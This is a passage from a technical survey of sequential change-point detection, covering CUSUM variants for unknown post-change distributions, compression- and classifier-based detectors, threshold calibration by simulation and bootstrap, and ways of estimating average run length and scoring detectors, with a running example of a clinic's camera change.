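$$W_n=\max\{W_{n-1},0\}+\log\frac{f_{\hat\theta_{n-1}}(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)},\qquad \hat\theta_{n-1}\ \text{estimated from}\ X_{n-w},\dots,X_{n-1}.$$

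The monitor stores $w$ observations and does work of order $w$ for each new one. The estimate used to score $X_n$ must exclude $X_n$ itself. If a clinic set $\hat\theta=X_n$, the Gaussian increment would be $X_n^2/2$, which is never negative, so the sum would climb even with the old camera still in use. When the estimate uses only earlier data, the density $f_{\hat\theta_{n-1}}$ is already fixed when $X_n$ arrives, so the likelihood ratio has mean 1 before the change. The martingale proof for the classical CUSUM then applies unchanged, and the ARL is at least $e^h$.

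Estimation error reduces the drift after the change. For a Gaussian mean the drift falls from $\theta^2/2$ to $\theta^2/2-1/(2w)$, and for $K$ unknown parameters it falls by about $K/(2w)$. A shift of 0.4 therefore produces an upward drift only if $w$ is at least 7. A window that is too long also slows detection, because for the first $w$ photographs after the change the estimate still includes old ones. With a shift of 0.4 and $h=\ln 1000$, the main terms of the delay bound in Xie and colleagues come to about 260 photographs for $w=10$, 150 for $w=30$ and 200 for $w=100$, against 86 for a CUSUM that uses the true shift. The best window grows like $\sqrt{\ln\gamma}$, so as false alarms become rarer it becomes negligible compared with the delay, and the ratio of the delay to the optimal delay tends to 1.

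The method needs the form of $f_1$ and the smallest shift of interest. While the old camera is in use, the Gaussian version has a drift of only $-1/(2w)$, because the estimate settles near the old mean. Xie and colleagues avoid such a small drift by setting a minimum for every estimate. A minimum of 0.5 gives a drift of about $-1/8$ before the change.

Each point in the simulations averages 1,000 runs. With a minimum of 0.5, a GLR with a window of 30 detected a shift of 1 faster than window-limited CUSUM, but a GLR with a window of 10 was much slower. For a shift of 0.5 the GLR had no advantage, and for 0.3 it was clearly worse even though it needs more computation. Users rarely know the best window in advance, so the simulations also include a method that runs one CUSUM for each window length from 1 to $W$ and stops at the first alarm. This lowers the guaranteed ARL to $e^h/W$, but with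 $W=15$ the method detected a shift of 1 nearly as fast as the best single window.

Ahad, Davenport and Xie (2022), in *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, estimate the new distribution from the $w$ observations after the one they score. The estimate contains no old data once the change has happened, but every decision comes $w$ observations late. They also address the unequal drifts that arise when a monitor must detect several changes with one threshold. If the standard deviation of the scores doubles from 1 to 2, the log-likelihood ratio gains 0.81 per photograph on average, but when it falls back from 2 to 1, the gain is only 0.32. They add the divergence $D(f_0\|f_{\hat\theta})$ to each increment and subtract an allowance, which makes both average gains equal to 1.13 minus the allowance. The increment is then no longer a log-likelihood ratio, so the $e^h$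 bound does not apply.

### Using a compressor as the estimate

Data compression offers a way to avoid choosing a family of densities. A code that suits a distribution $\mu$ spends about $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits on a sequence $x$. A *universal* code, such as the Lempel–Ziv methods behind common file compressors, comes close to that length per symbol without being told $\mu$. The negative of the compressed length, $-L(x)$, can therefore replace the unknown log-likelihood under $f_1$. Malik (2021), in *Sequential Change Detection through Empirical Distribution and Universal Codes*, describes a test of this kind by Jacob and Bansal, which raises an alarm when

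$$\max_{1\le k\le n}\Big\{-L(x_k,\dots,x_n)-\log_2 f_0(x_k,\dots,x_n)-(n-k+1)\lambda\Big\}\;\ge\;\log_2\gamma .$$

Here $\lambda$ is an allowance in bits per symbol. Malik writes the last penalty as $n\lambda$, but the proof uses a separate test from each start date, so the penalty should use the length of the segment instead of $n$.

Suppose the error rate in the stream of right and wrong answers rises from 10% to 40%, and four of the ten latest diagnoses show an error. A simple universal code first sends the number of errors, which has 11 possible values, and then which of the 210 arrangements of four errors occurred. Ignoring rounding, it uses $\log_2 11+\log_2 210\approx 11.2$ bits. A code built for the old error rate would use 14.2 bits, so the evidence for a change is 3.0 bits before the allowance. A CUSUM that used both true rates would have 4.5 bits of evidence. The 1.5-bit difference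 comes from having to learn the new rate, and for this code it grows only with the logarithm of the segment's length.

The false-alarm bound comes from Kraft's inequality, under which the sum of $2^{-L(x)}$ over all sequences of a given length is at most 1 for any code whose words can be told apart as they arrive. The code lengths thus behave like a probability distribution. While the old error rate holds, the test that starts at a given symbol has probability at most $2^{-m\lambda}/\gamma$ of stopping after exactly $m$ symbols. Summing over $m$ bounds the probability that this test ever stops by $1/(\gamma(2^\lambda-1))$, and Lorden's argument then gives an ARL of at least $\gamma(2^\lambda-1)$. The delay is asymptotically $\log_2\gamma/(D-\lambda)$, with the divergence $D$ in bits. In the example, $D=0.45$, and with $\lambda=0.1$, guaranteeing an ARL of 1,000 requires $\gamma\approx 13{,}900$.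 The delay is then about 39 diagnoses, not counting the extra delay from learning the new rate, compared with 22 when both rates are known.

The compressed length of a segment is not a sum of fixed contributions from its symbols, so this test can't be run by updating a single number either. The monitor needs a code length for every start date, so memory and computation grow with the stream unless the user limits the start dates to a window. Scores such as the classifier's confidence must also be sorted into a finite number of bins.

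Malik's own contribution is to replace $f_0$ with the symbol frequencies $\hat f_0$ in $n_0$ reference symbols. The allowance must now lie between $D(f_0\|\hat f_0)$ and $D(f_1\|\hat f_0)$, and the proof also requires it to exceed a term that depends on the rarest symbol. If the 10% error rate could be wrong by two percentage points, that term is $\log_2(0.10/0.08)\approx0.32$ bits, which is most of the 0.45 bits that the change provides. The ARL bound also cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon_0$, however high the threshold, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the probability that the frequencies differ from $f_0$ by more than the assumed tolerance. With 900 reference diagnoses and a tolerance of two points, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.045, so the guaranteed ARL is at most 22 diagnoses, though the true ARL may be far longer.

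Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions*, extend the result to Markov data, where each symbol depends on the one before. They estimate transition frequencies, so the reference must contain every pair of symbols that can occur. The test can detect when errors start to come in runs, even if their overall rate stays at 10%. The delay has the same form, with the divergence between the two processes measured per symbol, and the ARL bound again levels off for a fixed reference. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

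### Training a network to tell new data from old

Compressors do not work well on high-dimensional embeddings, but classifiers do. Suppose a network $\varphi$ receives photographs from the reference sample with label 0 and recent photographs from the stream with label 1, and training minimises the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems. With unlimited data from both distributions, the loss is

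$$\ell[\varphi]=\int\log\!\big(1+e^{\varphi(x)}\big)f_0(x)\,dx+\int\log\!\big(1+e^{-\varphi(x)}\big)f_1(x)\,dx .$$

Its derivative with respect to $\varphi(x)$ is $(f_0e^{\varphi}-f_1)/(1+e^{\varphi})$, which is zero when $\varphi(x)=\log(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$. The best possible classifier therefore outputs CUSUM's increment, though neither density appears in the training. Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection*, build a detector on this fact:

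1. Keep the latest $w$ observations from the stream and an equal number drawn from the reference sample.
2. Use a fraction $\alpha$ of each group to update the network.
3. Apply the network to the rest, and let $\eta_n$ be its average output on the held-back stream data minus its average output on the held-back reference data.
4. Update the sum with an allowance $\delta$: $W_n=\max\{0,\,W_{n-1}+\eta_n-\delta\}$.

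Holding data back prevents the network's memorization of its training examples from looking like a change. To see how large this effect can be, suppose the score is linear, each photograph is an embedding of 100 independent numbers with variance 1, and the score's weights are the difference between the averages of 100 stream and 100 reference photographs. If the detector computes $\eta$ on those same photographs, $\eta$ is the squared length of that difference, which averages 2 when nothing has changed. In one of the experiments by Gong and colleagues, a real shift gave a mean $\eta$ of 1.6 with the same amount of training data. On held-back data, $\eta$ has mean zero before a change, whatever the network has learned, because both groups come from $f_0$.

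The method stores the window and the network, and most of its computation is training. The delay again includes a term of about $w$. Gong and colleagues prove this for a simpler loss, under which a lightly trained network acts like a kernel and the drift is close to a squared MMD, as in KCUSUM. They leave ARL theory to future work and set the threshold by simulation. Detectors based on betting can also learn a classifier from the stream, and they have an ARL bound.

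The experiments in the paper's 2024 version use 100-dimensional data, a window of 200 split in half, and thresholds that give an ARL of 5,000. Each stream ends 5,000 observations after the change, so a mean delay of 5,000 means the method missed the change in all 400 streams. The second method in the table trains a similar classifier but does not add up evidence over time.

| Change | Network CUSUM | Classifier without a running sum | Window-limited CUSUM | CUSUM with both true distributions |
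|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, means of a few coordinates | 1,520 | 2,864 | 2,789 | 359 |
| Gaussian, covariance | 1,218 | 1,112 | 921 | 14 |
| Mixture gains a third component | 223 | 279 | 1,160 | 1 |
| Chi-square, 4 of 100 coordinates | 876 | 994 | 2,061 | 59 |
| Exponential, scale and location | 629 | 704 | 5,000 | 1 |

The network was the fastest practical method on most of the ten changes the paper tried, and the running sum usually helped. The classical methods relied on means and covariances and often failed when neither changed much. Even so, not knowing $f_1$ multiplied the delay by four in the table's first row and by more than 200 in the third. A clinic taking 40 photographs a day would wait more than a working week for the network's fastest detection in the table (223 photographs) and nearly eight working weeks for its slowest (1,520).

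The network also missed fewer changes on two particle-physics datasets. On the Higgs boson data, it missed none, while the window-limited GLR missed at least 97%. On data from a neutrino experiment, at a 10% chance of an alarm before the change, it missed 20% of the changes, while the classifier without a running sum missed 67%.

### Score functions and least favourable changes

Some models give a density only up to a constant. Energy-based models, for example, assign each image a number that ranks its plausibility, and turning those numbers into probabilities requires an integral over all possible images. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, avoid the constant with the Hyvärinen score, which uses only derivatives of the log-density:

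$$\mathcal S(x,p)=\tfrac12\big\|\nabla\log p(x)\big\|^2+\Delta\log p(x),\qquad z(x)=\mathcal S(x,f_0)-\mathcal S(x,f_1).$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient and $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives. Multiplying $p$ by a constant changes neither $\nabla\log p$ nor $\Delta\log p$. The method uses Page's recursion with $z$ as the increment. For the running example, $\mathcal S(x,N(\theta,1))=\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2-1$, so $z(x)=\theta x-\theta^2/2$, which is exactly the log-likelihood ratio.

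In general the two differ. The drift after the change is the *Fisher divergence*, half the mean squared distance between the gradients of the two log-densities. If $\rho>0$ satisfies $\mathbb E_\infty[e^{\rho z}]\le 1$, the ARL is at least $e^{\rho h}$ and the delay for a target ARL of $\gamma$ is about $\ln\gamma$ divided by $\rho$ times the Fisher divergence. When the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, the largest such $\rho$ is about 0.68 and the Fisher divergence is 1.125. Evidence then accumulates at a rate of 0.77 per photograph, about 5% less than the 0.81 for the likelihood ratio. Wu and colleagues estimate $\rho$ from past data by finding the positive value at which the average of $e^{\rho z}$ equals 1. Their method saves computing but still requires $f_1$, since it uses the gradients of both log-densities.

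*Sequential Change Point Detection via Denoising Score Matching* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines this increment with online learning. One network learns the gradient of $\log f_0$ from the reference sample. As each new observation arrives, a copy of that network takes a training step on the latest $w$ observations, and so comes to represent $f_1$. The training adds random noise to the data because a network learns gradients poorly where observations are scarce. More noise improves the estimate but blurs the distribution it describes, so a moderate amount works best. The delay bound divides the threshold by the Fisher divergence minus an error term, so it gives no guarantee for a change whose divergence is smaller than that error.

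A user who prefers not to estimate anything online can specify a class of possible changes and design for the hardest one, which in the simplest case is the smallest shift worth detecting. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* describes a version in which $f_0$ is also uncertain. The user specifies one class of distributions for normal operation and another for changes, then runs CUSUM on the *least favourable pair*, one member from each. When CUSUM uses likelihood ratios, the pre-change member must give the highest evidence of a change within its class, and the post-change member must give the lowest within its class.

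Suppose the old camera's mean could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, and the clinic wants to detect any new mean of at least 0.4. The least favourable pair is 0.1 and 0.4. The threshold $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$ for every old mean in the range. However, the divergence between the pair is only $0.3^2/2=0.045$, so at an ARL of 1,000 the worst-case delay is about 154 photographs, compared with 86 if the clinic knew that the old mean was 0 and the new one 0.4.

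The condition on the evidence is hard to check for images. The score-based version instead chooses the pair with the smallest Fisher divergence, which does not require normalising constants. If both classes are convex, meaning that every mixture of members is also a member, the drift after a change is at least that smallest divergence, whichever member of the second class the stream follows. The drift before a change is negative if the true old distribution is closer to the first member of the pair than to the second. The multiplier $\rho$ depends on the true old distribution, so the user needs reference data as well as the classes to set the threshold.

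A clinic could build the second class by photographing lesions with several phones, fitting a model to each phone's pictures and including every mixture of those models. The guarantee would then cover a switch to any of those phones or to a combination of them. A change caused by a smeared lens or an older group of patients would fall outside the class, and the sum could then keep drifting downward, as it does when a CUSUM is designed for a shift of 1 but the actual shift is 0.4.

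## Setting the threshold and measuring what it delivers

Most detectors that work without $f_1$ have no usable formula for the threshold $h$. Either the proven bound is far too loose, as for KCUSUM, or there is none, as for Gong and colleagues' network. People often take the cut-off from an ordinary hypothesis test instead, but a cut-off designed for one test behaves differently when the monitor repeats the test every day.

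### A cut-off meant for one test

Suppose the clinic compares the day's 40 photographs with the reference sample every evening and raises an alarm when the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed, is at most 5%. If the tests are independent, a false alarm comes every 20 working days on average, and the chance of 30 working days without one is $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. If the clinic tests 14 independent features every evening at the same cut-off, the chance of a false alarm is 51% each evening.

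Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove what a cut-off of $\alpha$ guarantees. If every p-value is valid whatever the earlier data were, the ARL is at least $1/\alpha$ tests. With no assumption about how the tests depend on each other, the chance of an alarm within the first $m$ tests is still at most $m\alpha$, and adding up the chances of having had no alarm gives

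$$\mathrm{ARL}\;\ge\;\sum_{m\ge1}\max\{0,\,1-(m-1)\alpha\}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\alpha}+\frac12 .$$

At a 5% cut-off, this guarantees an average of 10.5 tests up to the first alarm, instead of 20. In the worst case, exactly one of the first 20 tests gives an alarm, and each is equally likely to be the one.

The clinic's tests are not quite independent because they share a reference sample. An unrepresentative sample raises the chance of a false alarm every evening. Nguyen and Wang count this design as meeting their stronger condition, but it guarantees an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$ only on average over possible reference samples. The conditional ARL, for the sample the clinic actually drew, can be shorter.

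Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 features. Every daily batch came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature into bins and compares the share $q_i$ of the batch in each bin with the share $p_i$ of the reference:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

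Singh used ten bins and the usual cut-off of 0.2. The other detectors included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares cumulative distributions, the MMD, and a classifier trained to distinguish the batch from the reference. The table gives the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
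| Classifier with AUC of 0.6 or more | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| KS test at 5% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD test at 5% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

PSI gives false alarms on small batches because chance alone makes the bin shares differ from the reference. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference sample, PSI averages about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records when nothing has changed. For $n=50$ the average is 0.18, just under the cut-off of 0.2, and a single feature exceeds the cut-off on about 35% of days. With 14 independent features, at least one exceeds it almost every day. At $n=100$ the same approximation predicts about 7 days with alarms, far fewer than the 29 that Singh counted. The difference probably comes from features with very uneven values, which leave some bins nearly empty. The false-alarm rate at a fixed cut-off of 0.2 therefore changes with the batch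 size and probably with how each feature is distributed.

The KS and MMD tests, by contrast, gave fewer false alarms than their nominal rate implies. Across the ten batch sizes that Singh tried, from 50 to 500, the KS test gave 11 false alarms in 1,500 simulated days and the MMD test gave 9, whereas a test with a true 5% rate would have given about 75. The MMD test lost sensitivity as a result, and detected almost none of the shifts that Singh added to the age feature.

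Overlapping windows make the false alarm rate even harder to predict. Cobb and Van Looveren ran a KS test after every observation, comparing the latest $w$ observations with 3,000 reference scores at a cut-off of 1 in 1,000. Independent tests would have given an ARL of about 1,000. The actual ARL was 11 times as long for $w=100$ and 72 times as long for $w=500$, because a window that has just passed the test shares nearly all its data with the next one. With $w=500$ and 40 photographs a day, a clinic aiming for one false alarm every 25 working days would get one about every seven years, and the monitor would be correspondingly slow to detect a new camera.

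### Finding the threshold by simulation

The alternative is to choose $h$ by measuring run times directly. The procedure works for any detector:

1. Divide the reference data. Build the detector from one part and keep the other part for calibration.
2. Draw scores at random, with replacement, from the calibration part and feed them to the detector as if they were arriving from the clinic.
3. When the statistic reaches a trial threshold $h$, record how many scores it took.
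4. Repeat this many times and average the run times.
5. If the average is below the target ARL, raise $h$. If it is above the target, lower $h$. Return to step 2.
6. Once the average is close enough, estimate the ARL again with new random draws, because a search tends to stop at a threshold whose average happened to look right.

Most detectors compute their statistic without using $h$, so the search for a threshold needs only one set of runs. The user runs each stream until the statistic passes a high threshold and records when it first passed each lower level. Averaging these times across streams gives the ARL at every threshold up to the high one. In the running example, the ARL grows by about 10% for each 0.1 added to $h$, so a clinic that measured an ARL of 938 when it wanted 1,000 would raise the threshold by less than 0.1.

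The division in step 1 matters for detectors that compare the stream with stored data. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, point out that if a simulated window shares photographs with the reference sample, it looks more similar to that sample than a window of new photographs would. The simulated threshold is then too low, and the real monitor raises too many false alarms.

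### How many runs are enough

If each observation independently triggers an alarm with probability $\pi$, the run length has a geometric distribution. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) gives its mean as $1/\pi$ and its standard deviation as $\sqrt{1-\pi}/\pi$, which is almost the same number when alarms are rare. The average of $N$ runs therefore has a standard error of about

$$\frac{\mathrm{ARL}}{\sqrt N}.$$

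With 400 runs the error is 5%, and a 95% interval extends about 10% either way. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10,000 runs. In the running example 5% is accurate enough, because it corresponds to an error of 0.05 in $h$ and a tenth of a photograph in the delay. At an ARL of 1,000, 400 runs use 400,000 scores. Page's recursion can process these in a moment, but Gong and colleagues' network would need 400,000 rounds of training.

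CUSUM's run times before a false alarm are nearly geometric, even though the sum accumulates evidence over many observations. The sum starts afresh whenever it returns to zero, so each climb from zero has the same small chance of reaching $h$, and the number of climbs before a false alarm is geometric. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that as the threshold rises, the run time divided by its mean approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous version of the geometric. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) simulated ten million runs for each of four detectors and found a close match at an ARL of only 200.

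The geometric approximation is poorer for detectors designed for tiny shifts. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) found that run times of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic were close to geometric at an ARL of 100 when the target shift was 0.5 or 1 standard deviations, but deviated substantially for target shifts of 0.1 and 0.01. A quick check is to compare the standard deviation of the simulated run times with their mean.

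When the run time is geometric, the ARL also determines its whole distribution. With an ARL of 1,000, half of all runs end within 693 photographs and one in ten within 105.

### Skewed scores

Simulation avoids assuming that scores are normal. When they aren't, a threshold based on that assumption can give an ARL far from the target. In *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, Chatterjee and Qiu (2009) chose a threshold that would give a classical CUSUM an ARL of 200 on normal data, then ran it on skewed data with the same mean and variance. The actual ARL was about 670 with the skew in one direction and 120 in the other. Their table lists 670 for right-skewed scores, but the labels seem to be reversed, because right-skewed scores include more very high values, which push an upward CUSUM over its threshold sooner.

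Their own method replaces the single threshold with a sequence of them. It counts the observations since the sum was last zero and uses a separate threshold for each count up to a maximum, typically 30 to 50, and one more for all higher counts. To find the thresholds, the method estimates a smooth density from the reference data and draws new scores from it (a smoothed bootstrap), because redrawing the stored scores could never produce one above the largest in the sample. The first guess for each threshold is a high percentile of the simulated sums at that count. The method then scales all the thresholds together until the simulated ARL reaches the target.

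With a known pre-change distribution, the sequence gave ARLs of 201, 207 and 195 on normal data and the two kinds of skewed data. With only 1,000 reference observations and at least 30 separate thresholds, the ARLs were still between 184 and 207. Each of these averages came from 100 runs, so the differences from 200 could be noise. The search for the thresholds also averaged 100 runs at a time and stopped when the average was within 2% of the target. The standard error was 10%, so 100 runs were too few to check the average that precisely.

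The effect on detection delay is less clear. On right-skewed data with a shift of 0.5, the bootstrap method took 10 observations to detect the change in the experiment with a known distribution and about 100 in the other. The classical chart's delay also rose, from 17 to 78, so the two experiments probably differed in more than whether the distribution was known.

### Scores that depend on each other

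Drawing single photographs at random removes any dependence between consecutive ones. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with every further step. A long sum of such scores has three times the variance of a sum of independent ones. A Brownian approximation like Siegmund's then gives the running example an ARL of roughly 15 to 40 photographs, but a clinic that calibrated on shuffled scores would expect 938. Negative correlation makes false alarms rarer, because high and low scores cancel.

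*Block bootstrap* methods preserve the dependence between nearby observations by drawing runs of consecutive observations and joining them end to end. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a block bootstrap to set a CUSUM threshold, adjusting $h$ until the ARL on the resampled series matches the target. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) compared this approach with a threshold from a parametric formula. The formula gave ARLs that were too short on positively correlated data and too long on negatively correlated data. The block bootstrap, with blocks of 50, came closer to the target in both cases, and longer blocks came closer still.

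Blocks must be long compared with the time over which scores remain correlated, because the dependence breaks at every join, but longer blocks leave fewer different ones to draw from. The sunspot study increases the block length until the resampled series reproduces most of the original autocorrelation. For the clinic, a natural block is a full working day, which preserves the daily cycle in patients' ages. A calibration sample of 1,000 photographs then contains only 25 days, and resampling cannot show how the monitor would react to a seasonal pattern absent from those days.

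The same simulation can control the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period instead of the ARL. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, generate 2,000 block-resampled paths of a chosen length and record the highest value that CUSUM reaches on each. The threshold is the smallest value reached by at most a share $\alpha$ of the paths. If $\alpha$ is 5%, about 100 paths reach the threshold, so the estimated false-alarm probability has a relative error of about 10%.

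### Thresholds that change with time

A detector that recomputes a distance over a sliding window of $W$ observations has an uneven false-alarm rate if its threshold is fixed. It can't raise an alarm until the window is full. If the first full window has a chance $\alpha$ of exceeding the threshold, later windows have a lower one, because they share data with windows that have already passed. Cobb and colleagues lower the threshold over the first $W$ tests so that each test has the same chance of a false alarm, given that no earlier test raised one. With 1,000 reference observations and $W=25$, their procedure works as follows:

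1. Choose 951 reference observations at random, without replacement, as the comparison sample. The other 49 form a short stream.
2. Compute the distance between the comparison sample and each of the 25 successive windows in that stream.
3. Repeat both steps 25,000 times.
4. Set the first threshold at the level that a share $\alpha$ of the first windows exceed, where $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the target ARL.
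5. Discard the streams that exceeded it, and choose the next threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the remaining streams exceed it. Continue in this way to the 25th window.
6. Use the 25th threshold from then on.

Cobb and colleagues stop at the 25th window because its observations have by then been included in as many passed tests as those in any later window. The procedure doesn't depend on which distance is used, and they applied it to the MMD and to the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which is the integral of the squared difference between two densities.

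They compared the results with two fixed-threshold methods, the Scan B-statistic with its analytical threshold and an existing LSDD detector with a bootstrap threshold. The comparison used simulated data and target ARLs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The table gives the average gap between the actual and target ARL.

| Method | Gaussian data | Uniform data |
|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic, fixed threshold | 25% | 20% |
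| MMD, time-varying thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Existing LSDD detector, fixed threshold | 20% | 19% |
| LSDD, time-varying thresholds | 1.0% | 1.4% |

With a fixed threshold, the B-statistic's ARL on uniform data was about 30% too long when the target was 128 and about 30% too short when it was 1,024, so no single correction factor would have worked for both targets.

The 1% figures are averages over 100 separately configured detectors, but a clinic would configure only one. At a target of 1,024, only about 24 of the 25,000 simulated streams lie above the last threshold, which the detector uses almost all the time. The false-alarm rate at that threshold is therefore uncertain by about 20% in any one configuration. More simulated streams would reduce this error, but not the error from the reference sample.

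Better calibration did not make detection faster. At equal ARLs, the MMD detector and the B-statistic had practically the same delays on all four simulated changes. In a more realistic test on tissue scans from several hospitals, Cobb and colleagues used 20,000 reference scans, a window of 100 and a target ARL of 5,000. The detector ran for an average of 4,949 scans before a false alarm, and it detected a switch to a new hospital after an average of 52.8 scans.

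A constant false-alarm chance makes an alarm easier to interpret. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per photograph, the clinic has a 3.9% chance of a false alarm each day, whether the monitor started yesterday or last year. If a real change happens on one working day in 250 and the monitor detects it promptly, about one alarm in eleven is real, and the staff can use that figure for every alarm. If the false-alarm rate varied over time, that fraction would vary too, and the staff would not know its value on a given day.

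If the false-alarm rate is constant, the ARL also determines the probability of a false alarm within $H$ observations, which is $1-(1-1/\mathrm{ARL})^H$. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists both criteria as common, along with the probability of a false alarm at any time. Limiting this last probability requires a different kind of threshold, such as the $1/\alpha$ that betting methods use.

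### Comparing detectors at the same ARL

A comparison of delays is fair only if the detectors have the same ARL. In the running example, lowering $h$ from 5 to 4 cuts the delay from 10.3 photographs to 8.3, but also cuts the ARL from 938 to about 340. Reporting only the delays would make this look like a 20% improvement.

Cobb and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the ARLs that competing detectors actually reached and reconfiguring their own detectors to match. They reported the fractional reduction in run time caused by a change, $(\mathrm{ARL}-\text{delay})/\mathrm{ARL}$, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. They placed the change just after the window had filled with old data, the hardest moment for a windowed detector.

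Nie and Yue calibrated their CUSUM and ten other methods to target ARLs of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and checked the results on 2,000 new paths of 200 steps. At the target of 1,000, nearly all the competitors had estimated ARLs between about 850 and 1,150. Their own method gave no false alarm at all in four of the five tasks. If the false-alarm rate is constant, 400,000 steps without an alarm imply, with 95% confidence, that the ARL is at least

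$$\frac{400{,}000}{\ln 20}\approx 133{,}500 .$$

The method's threshold was therefore much higher than the target required. It still detected almost every change in the first window after the change happened, so the unequal ARLs can't explain its lead. The lead more likely comes from learning its score from labelled examples of the fault.

### Runs that end before an alarm

Recordings and simulations often stop before the detector raises an alarm. Many evaluations, including the KCUSUM tests on simulated molecules, average only the runs that ended in an alarm. If the true ARL is 1,000 and every recording has 1,000 observations, about 63% of the runs end in a false alarm, after an average of only 418 observations. Counting the unfinished runs as 1,000 raises the average to 632, which is still far too low. Dividing the total number of observations by the number of alarms gives the correct value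 of 1,000, but only because the false-alarm rate is constant.

Some fields use a truncated average on purpose. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) considers production runs of $I$ inspections and counts a run without an alarm as $I+1$. A target average of $I$ is only one below the maximum, so false alarms must be rare to meet it. With a constant false alarm rate, the chance of a false alarm during a run is about $2/(I+1)$, or 4% for 50 inspections. The target is therefore much stricter than the paper's description of it as about one false alarm per run.

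Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, correct the average with a tool from medical statistics. A patient who is alive when a study ends has an unknown survival time, but the study still shows that the patient lived at least that long. In the same way, a stream without a false alarm contributes information up to its end or up to its real change, whichever comes first. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance that a detector is still running after time $t$ is

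$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\Big(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\Big),$$

where $d_j$ is the number of streams with an alarm at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ is the number still under observation just before it. The estimated ARL is the area under this curve.

Take five unchanged recordings. Three have false alarms at photographs 40, 90 and 150, and two end without an alarm at photographs 100 and 200. The estimated chance of still running falls to 0.8 at photograph 40 and to 0.6 at photograph 90. By photograph 150 only two recordings remain, so the alarm there halves it to 0.3. The area up to photograph 200 is

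$$40\times1+50\times0.8+60\times0.6+50\times0.3=131 .$$

The three finished runs alone average 93. Even 131 is probably too low, because it leaves out everything after photograph 200, when the detector has an estimated 30% chance of still running.

Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting runs short never biases the corrected estimate more than it biases the average over finished runs. They estimate delays in the same way, excluding streams with an alarm before the change and treating a missed change as a delay of unknown length. In their simulations, the corrected estimates followed the true values closely until the ARL approached the length of the longest recording. No method can estimate an ARL beyond that point without an assumption about the alarm rate, such as that it stays constant. On 51,326 smartphone recordings of people's movements, with lengths from 1 to 54,401, the corrected estimates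 remained stable at high thresholds, where few runs finish and the usual averages became erratic.

The correction assumes that the length of a recording is unrelated to when the detector would have raised an alarm. A clinic that ends a recording whenever the photographs start to look strange would violate this assumption.

### Early, late and repeated alarms

Many benchmarks let the detector continue after an alarm, so one stream can contain several alarms. Suppose the camera changes at photograph 1,000 and the monitor raises alarms at photographs 995, 1,030, 1,040 and 1,600. An evaluation based on the ARL stops at the first alarm and records a false alarm at 995. Evaluations that continue past the first alarm need rules for scoring all four.

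Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, set a maximum delay after each known change. The first alarm within that period is a true detection, any further alarms within it are repeats, and all the others are false. With a maximum delay of 500, the alarm at 1,030 is the detection, the one at 1,040 is a repeat, and those at 995 and 1,600 are false. Repeats carry no penalty. The overall score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

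$$M_1=\text{share of changes detected}\times(1-\text{share of false alarms})\times\Big(1-\frac{\text{mean delay}}{\text{maximum delay}}\Big),$$

where the share of false alarms leaves out the repeats. In the example, the detector finds the only change, two of its three counted alarms are false, and the delay is 30, so the score is $1\times0.33\times0.94\approx0.31$.

The share of alarms that are false doesn't measure how often false alarms occur. A detector that raises one false alarm over 1,000 observations scores the same as one that raises one over 100,000, if both detect the same changes. Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors, including CUSUM, with default settings on 16 datasets, so their ranking compares default thresholds as well as methods. The false alarm rate also depends on the monitored model. In a separate test on one stream, CUSUM's false alarms were on average about 91,000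 observations apart when it monitored the errors of a simple Bayesian classifier and 29,000 apart when it monitored those of an adaptive decision tree.

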